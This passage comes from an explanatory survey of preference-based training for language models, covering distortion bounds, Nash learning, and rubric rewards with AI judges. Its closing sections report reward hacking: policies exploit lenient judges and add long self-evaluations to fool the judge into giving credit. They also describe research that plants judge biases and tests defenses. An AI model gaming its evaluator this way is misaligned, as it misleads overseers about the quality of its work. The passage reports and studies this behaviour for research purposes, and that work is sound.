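(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

for large numbers of answers. For k = 5 this is 2.53. If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. More consistent people make the problem worse, because someone who always picks the answer they like better reveals nothing about how much better they like it.

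The usual method, which fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons, has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues showed that, without a limit on how far the policy can move, the method's distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or about 5.5 at k = 4.6. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered this bound to twice the formula, or about 4.7, for any number of answers.

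When training limits how far the policy can drift from the original, the worst case can grow exponentially with k. If people disagree, one set of scores may not fit all the comparisons, and training then fits the most common pairs best. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve an answer C that the original policy almost never gives. The limit keeps the policy away from C, so it has to choose between the other two answers, A and B, whose scores may be in the wrong order. This failure requires the compared answers to differ greatly from those the policy normally gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared answers match the policy's usual ones.

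### How much the missing amounts matter

Whitfill and Slocum's proof assumes that people always answer the same comparison the same way. In practice people are inconsistent, and their inconsistency can reveal how strong a preference is. If one person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, repeating each comparison many times reveals the gap between the values that person assigns to any two answers, which is enough to find the best policy. This method fails for large gaps. With a gap of 100, the person would pick the worse answer about once in 10⁴³ comparisons, so a developer could never distinguish it from a gap of 50. Real datasets also rarely repeat a comparison.

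Whether choice frequencies reveal which prompt matters more also depends on the formula for how people choose. Zhao and colleagues consider people who choose A over B with probability u_A/(u_A + u_B), which is the original form of the Bradley–Terry model with an answer's value as its strength. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 then produce the same choice frequencies as values of 0.02 and 0.01, so the frequencies can't be used to tell which prompt matters more. They prove that the worst distortion in this case grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies, which is faster than the square root of that number.

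Another reply is that a policy may not have to do worse on one prompt to do better on another. A sufficiently flexible policy could give the better medical advice and write the better greeting, knowing only how the answers to each prompt rank. The proofs about prompts rule this out by limiting which policies are available. Gölz and colleagues allow a separate choice for every prompt, so extra flexibility doesn't remove the loss caused by disagreement between people unless the policy can also give different people different answers.

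In practice, networks have limited capacity and a drift penalty discourages every change, so some trade-offs between prompts remain. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test prompts while training with DPO. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it started. That is consistent with trade-offs, though labelling errors or chance could also raise the loss on some prompts. Even where trade-offs exist, recording how much better one response is than another helps only if the training algorithm keeps that information, and normalizing scores within each group discards much of the information about how those amounts differ between prompts.

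A third reply is that worst cases may be rare. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, point out that real preferences often have a structure that rules out the most damaging examples. They give a fast way to calculate the distortion for a particular set of rankings, if each voter's values add up to 1. The method relies on their proof that, in the worst case, each voter values their top few options equally and the rest at zero.

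For the three rankings in the Borda example, the worst case for choosing A is that all three strategies have a value of 1/3 on prompts 1 and 2, while on prompt 3 B has a value of 1 and the others have 0. B's total is then 5/3 and A's is 2/3, a distortion of 2.5. So a developer who knew only the rankings could be sure that choosing A gives at least 40% of the best possible value. Ebadian and colleagues also found that exact limits for small numbers of options are much better than the general formulas suggest.

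*Beyond the worst case* (2023) proves that when every ranking is equally likely, even the average distortion can grow in proportion to the number of options under any voting rule, which makes choosing at random almost as good as voting. But people usually agree about which answers are good much more than this condition implies.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into error-free comparisons, one per person. The general guarantee is useless for such comparisons because k is infinite. A method that gave everybody the same mixture of coffees had a distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. Letting the mixture depend on facts such as age and coffee expertise reduced this to 1.08.

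These losses are small, but there was little room for larger ones, since serving all four coffees equally often, without using any feedback, had a distortion of only 1.12. A coffee someone dislikes does far less harm than dangerous medical advice. In Whitfill and Slocum's data, by contrast, labellers valued one improvement almost 50 times as highly as another. Comparisons are therefore most likely to mislead when a few prompts matter far more than the rest.

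A developer may not need an amount for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps distortion below a constant by asking each voter for only a few amounts. The number of amounts per voter grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of options, and *Beyond the worst case* proves that it must grow at least with the logarithm. If the voters are prompts, the developer needs a few amounts for each prompt, which is less work than getting one for every pair but still a lot.

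### Preferences that go round in circles

Comparisons can also express preferences that scores cannot, such as an engineer's preference for whichever of two robots is better on at least two of three features.

| Robot | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The engineer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. A Bradley–Terry model trained equally on all three pairs would give all three robots the same score. The same table can describe three people who each rate the robots in one column and then take a majority vote. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which each voter has a consistent order but the group does not.

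Preferences between policies can form a cycle even when every answer has a definite value. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), one policy produces 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, another 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7, and the higher number wins. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 5/9 of the time. Yet all three produce 5 on average, so if the numbers are the true values, the policies are equally good. The cycle appears because a win by 8 counts the same as a win by 1.

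The robots' cycle would also disappear if the engineer added up the three columns, since every robot totals 6. A single score is therefore adequate for people willing to trade one feature against another at a fixed rate.

### When one number is enough

Reinforcement learning usually relies on what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number. Bowling (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither accepts nor rejects it but sets out the conditions under which it holds. They build on four classic conditions for preferences, which Whitfill and Slocum's theory also assumes:

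- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, it remains better when both become part of a gamble with the same chance of the same third outcome.

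Adding up rewards over time requires a further assumption about how the person weighs sooner against later.

Reasonable people can have preferences that violate completeness or continuity. A person violates completeness if they can't choose between protecting a user's privacy and warning that user's family, but don't consider the two equally good. A person violates continuity if they think no improvement in style could justify even the smallest chance of dangerous medical advice, and they couldn't assign a finite value to avoiding that advice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a single reward excludes goals that a person can't compare or measure on a common scale.

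Even preferences that meet the four conditions may be impossible to express as a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed this way. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and can keep left or right in each. Its owner is happy with left both times or right both times, but not with a mixture. There are four possible rewards, one for each direction in each room. The two consistent routes together collect each reward once, and so do the two mixed routes. Their totals are equal, so the two consistent routes can't both earn more than the two mixed ones. The owner can solve this by letting the reward in the second room depend on what the robot did in the first.

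### Learning without a score

Another approach is to train on the preferences themselves. In Nash learning, a network takes two answers together and predicts which one people would prefer. Because it doesn't score each answer separately, it can represent cycles. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the robots, that policy chooses each one a third of the time, like a good player of rock, paper, scissors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls such a policy a von Neumann winner.

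Developers can add a drift penalty for both the policy and its imagined opponent. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses this version to train diffusion models.

Nash learning also handles disagreement better. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee, 2.34 in their example, for any limit on drift and any choice of pairs. The policy has to win at least half of its comparisons against every permitted opponent, including the one with the highest average value, so that opponent can't be better by more than the guarantee allows. But Nash learning doesn't recover the missing amounts. In the Borda example, A beats both rivals on two prompts out of three, so Nash learning would choose A as well.

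In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) criticize Nash learning as too pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. They propose moving repeatedly from one answer to another, favoring moves to answers that people prefer to the current one. They also prove that when cycles are weak, their method, Nash learning and an ordinary reward produce almost the same policy. Abandoning scores is therefore worthwhile only if strong cycles are common in people's preferences.

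### Contests over long tasks

Nash learning gets harder when an attempt has thousands of steps, because there are far more possible histories to compare. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, avoid this by comparing single moments, each consisting of a situation and the action taken in it. In their Markov decision contest, a margin M(x, y) measures how strongly the user prefers moment x to moment y. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero, with each policy's moments drawn from its long-run behaviour.

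An ordinary reward r is the special case M(x, y) = r(x) − r(y). Its margins add up, so if x beats y by 2 and y beats z by 3, then x beats z by 5. Margins in the contest don't have to add up, so they can also form cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal without using information from earlier steps, provided that every policy eventually settles into one recurring set of situations. They also show that a contest can be solved about as efficiently as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. With 20 situations and four actions, there are about a trillion policies that always take the same action in the same situation. Their method finds the best policy, which may choose among actions at random, by solving a set of linear equations and inequalities with 101 unknowns.

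For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues developed an algorithm that improves the policy step by step, and tested it on 13 simulated robot tasks of up to 2,048 steps. The preferences contained cycles in two of the tasks. One of these used a walking robot and a best-two-out-of-three rule, under which the optimal policy spends equal time on each of the three features. In the other 11 tasks, the margins were differences in an ordinary reward, and no task in the main comparison used human judgements. Colaço Carr and colleagues conclude that their algorithm learns significantly more efficiently than an earlier preference method, but their summary of the evidence is more modest. On 12 of the 13 tasks, the algorithm's confidence interval was above the earlier method's or overlapped with it, and an overlap can't show which method is better. The experiments show that the approach can handle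 long tasks, but they don't measure how often people's preferences require it.

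## Written criteria and AI judges

A program can check a number but not whether a medical explanation is sound, and people can't read millions of explanations. Some developers therefore split the work. People or a language model write a list of criteria for a task, called a rubric. A second language model, the AI judge, decides whether an attempt meets each criterion, and a fixed rule turns its verdicts into a reward:

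reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

With a single criterion and an exact checker, this becomes the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

### Four criteria for a medical answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm him.

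Suppose attempt A works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq, while attempt B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation. The table uses four of the seven criteria in the published rubric, with their original weights.

| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
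| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | 8/17 = 0.47 | 9/17 = 0.53 |

If the weight for showing the steps rises from 3 to 5, A gets 10/19, or 0.53, and B gets 9/19, or 0.47. A now scores higher even though it recommends five times the proper dose. In a GRPO group of two, this small change would make the update reinforce A instead of B.

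For training, Gunjal and colleagues gave a weight of 1.0 to criteria labelled essential, 0.7 to important ones and 0.3 to optional ones. The first two criteria in the table are essential and the other two are important, so both attempts score 1.7 out of 3.4, which is different again from the earlier results.

### Rubrics for single attempts

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In a smaller experiment, they compared several rewards on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors.

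| What the judge saw when rating an answer from 1 to 10 | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Also a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Also a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Also a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric written without one, so much of the gain seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains. In all three rubric rows, the judge read the criteria, decided how to weigh them, and gave one overall rating. In the main experiments, this worked better than combining the criteria with fixed weights, which Gunjal and colleagues found easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

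Training with rubrics has an advantage on HealthBench because HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that has neither problem, rubrics improved on plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Gunjal and colleagues chose rubrics as a middle way between right-or-wrong checks and human preferences. They argue that reward models trained on preferences need many comparisons and tend to learn superficial features such as length.

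### Comparing two attempts criterion by criterion

A team at Alibaba prefers paired judging. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, argue that separate totals work only if the judge applies the same standard to every prompt, every criterion and every attempt, which is the calibration problem that human raters have. They also doubt that a list written in advance can anticipate what will separate two good answers. Their system works as follows:

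1. The judge lists the main differences between two attempts.
2. Following general written guidelines, it writes weighted criteria about those differences.
3. For each criterion, it scores the first attempt against the second from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better).
4. A program calculates the weighted average.
5. For requirements that can be checked on a single attempt, such as a word limit, the system adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

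With the bicarbonate criteria, B might get −2 each for the formula and the steps, and +2 each for the dose and the explanation. The weighted average is 2/17, or +0.12, so B wins again. Paired scoring differs more from separate yes-or-no checks when both attempts meet a criterion. If both explained the partial dose but B did so more clearly, separate checks would give them equal credit, while the comparison could give B +1. However, averaging the grades assumes they are equally spaced.

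Jia and colleagues first tested their judge on four benchmarks that require it to pick the better of two answers. Paired judging averaged 89.4%, a version that scored attempts separately 86.1%, and the best conventional reward model 84.3%. These benchmarks suit paired judging because they consist of pairs. The team then trained one of the company's own models with each kind of reward, keeping everything else the same:

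| Benchmark | Conventional reward model | Rubrics, separate scores | Rubrics, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| **Average** | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

JudgeMark-v2 accounts for about half of the advantage of paired over separate scoring, and the paired version had the worst result on EQ-Bench. The results support paired judging for this system, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on which benchmarks are used.

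The system's fifth step brings back exact checks wherever possible. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Irrelevant features

Some evidence favours having the judge score each answer separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two chatbot answers an AI judge preferred. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. This reversed about 35% of the preferences when the judge compared the answers, but only 9% when it rated each from 1 to 7.

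In a second test, both answers followed all the instructions equally well. Judges gave the two answers the same rating 85% to 93% of the time when they rated them separately, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when they compared them.

A judge that detected no differences between answers would also do well on these two tests, so Tripathi and colleagues ran a third, in which one answer broke some of the instructions but sounded more assertive. Separate ratings still identified the correct answer about as well as before. Comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when the assertive answer broke only one or two of the three instructions.

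Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that in earlier work, comparisons tended to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgement. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a judge from content, Jia and colleagues' Open Rubric System scored 93.0% with paired judging and 91.1% with separate scores. These results may be compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues, whose judges gave a single overall verdict. Jia and colleagues' judge was newer and had to go through specific differences. When it skipped the list of differences, its paired score fell to 91.8%.

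### The order in which a judge reads

Another weakness of paired judging is that the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each without allowing ties. Swapping the order changed the preferred summary in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed with the order had agreed with the correct answer 47% to 51% of the time, about what chance would give, compared with 60% to 69% for stable verdicts.

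The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, as Jia and colleagues did in their benchmark tests. This doubles the number of judgements.

Order also affects judges that score each answer separately. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, changed the order in which a rubric listed its possible scores. An unbiased judge would choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. Reordering the scores changed which answer came top for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge. Averaging over ten random orders helped some judges, and averaging over three gave them about two-thirds of that improvement.

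Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that order effects matter less than these figures suggest, because they occur mostly between items of similar quality. They had six judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. When the order changed, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict for only 22% of all pairs and otherwise always chose the first text. Yet its final ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78% of its verdicts.

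This is reassuring for ranking 200 texts, because each text takes part in many comparisons and the pairs that are far apart determine most of the order. It is less reassuring for reinforcement learning, because attempts at the same prompt come from the same policy, so many of the pairs will be close, and each attempt may take part in only one comparison.

### Contradictions and cycles

The same judge's scores can also conflict with its pairwise comparisons, as people's do. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that when Llama-3.1-70B scored responses separately and also compared them, the results conflicted for 23% of pairs. This figure includes pairs that received equal scores but had a clear winner in the comparison. Equal scores are common on a five-point scale.

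Using a finer scale and the judge's probabilities for each score reduced the conflicts to 15%. For example, if a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the answer gets 4.4. Another answer with probabilities of 90% and 10% gets 4.1. Taking only the most likely score would give both answers a 4.

Comparisons can form cycles as well. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three models at a time. Its preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of the instructions, and those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. Brocai and Becker tested newer judges and found almost no full cycles. In most of the inconsistencies they found, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This is reasonable if two differences too small to notice add up to a noticeable one.

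### One reference answer for every attempt

Comparing every pair in a group of 16 attempts takes 120 judgements. Comparing each attempt with one fixed reference answer takes 16 and puts the attempts on one scale, where zero means "as good as the reference". The judge can place one attempt at +0.3 and another at −0.2 without comparing them directly. The scores can also show progress, because the reference stays the same while the policy improves.

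A score of zero represents the same quality across prompts only if the reference answers are equally good. An attempt can score +0.3 against a poor reference and still be worse than one that scores −0.2 against an excellent reference. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the zero point, so a fixed reference is more useful with GRPO for reducing the number of judgements and tracking progress.

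A reference much better or worse than the attempts distinguishes poorly between them. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured this on a benchmark of 750 prompts, using each of 22 language models in turn as the reference. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat all the others on about 500 prompts, so those prompts gave little information about how the others compared. With o3 as the reference, only 45% of the comparisons separated a given pair of models, against 61% with o3-mini, the best reference. At o3's rate, it would take 1,372 prompts to reliably detect a small difference between two models (a 55–45 split of the prompts that separated them). References in the middle of the ranking generally worked best.

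The same problem arises in training as the policy's answers become better than the reference answers. If each answer beats the reference 98% of the time, all 16 answers in a group will win 72% of the time, and with plain win-or-lose rewards those groups provide no training signal. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), which rewards the probability of beating a reference answer, presents this fading signal as an advantage because it stops the policy from over-optimizing prompts it already handles well. But the fading signal also stops the policy from learning to write anything much better than the reference.

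In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba avoided this by picking one attempt at random from each group as the reference and comparing the others with it. An attempt earns +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise. The fourth-best of 16 attempts would beat 12 of the other 15, so its average reward is +0.6, but it gets −1 whenever one of the three better attempts is the reference. This method keeps the reference at the policy's current level, but it makes the rewards noisier and leaves them without a fixed zero point. If there are no ties, wins and losses balance on average however good the policy becomes, so the average reward can't show whether the policy is improving.

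### Judges that give credit too easily

A later Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), found serious problems with rubric rewards. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the verdicts. The researchers calculated how often all three disagreed with the training judge on criteria it had just started to count as met.

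During medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, crediting an answer for something it hadn't stated, or accepting the right topic in place of the exact claim. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

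The reward from the weak judge kept rising even after the checkers' scores peaked, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable those answers were under the policy with and without the rubric. As the policy learned, the two probabilities moved closer together. In the runs with the weak judge, they stopped converging midway through training, at about the time the checkers' scores peaked.

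### Criteria that nobody wrote

A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. The three checkers preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without the rubrics. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

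The checkers were also AI models, so their overall preferences are an imperfect measure of quality. AI judges tend to favour long answers, but these preferred the shorter ones, so length bias is unlikely to explain their preferences.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should contain, but anticipating every false statement it might make is almost impossible. In the bicarbonate example, attempt B could add three invented side effects and still score 0.53. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether a better balance of criteria would prevent the decline, so the imbalance is only a plausible cause.

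Adding negative criteria may not be enough. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing the criteria for common mistakes left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model has trouble predicting which mistakes matter. The wording of the criteria may also have contributed. Their training rule gives credit when an answer meets a criterion of this kind, so each one should describe good behaviour, but the one in the published bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks". A judge that took this literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

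The same tests give little evidence that the weights help. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score slightly, to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Having a broad list of criteria seems to have helped more than labeling how important each one was. Weights can still do harm when a program adds them up, as the reversal between attempts A and B shows.

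### Answers written to please the judge

A policy can also address the judge directly. In earlier work that Mahmoud and colleagues cite, models fooled the judge into giving credit by adding long evaluations of their own answers. The developers responded with criteria against such tricks. *Writing-Zero* describes similar behaviour with conventional reward models, where models added lengthy explanations of how well their creative writing met the user's request, even when it didn't.

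How a policy exploits a judge's biases is hard to study in ordinary training because the judge can have several unknown biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a policy begins to exploit them.

Two other projects try to prevent the exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list. This can't add missing criteria, so it offers little protection against the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues found. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins.
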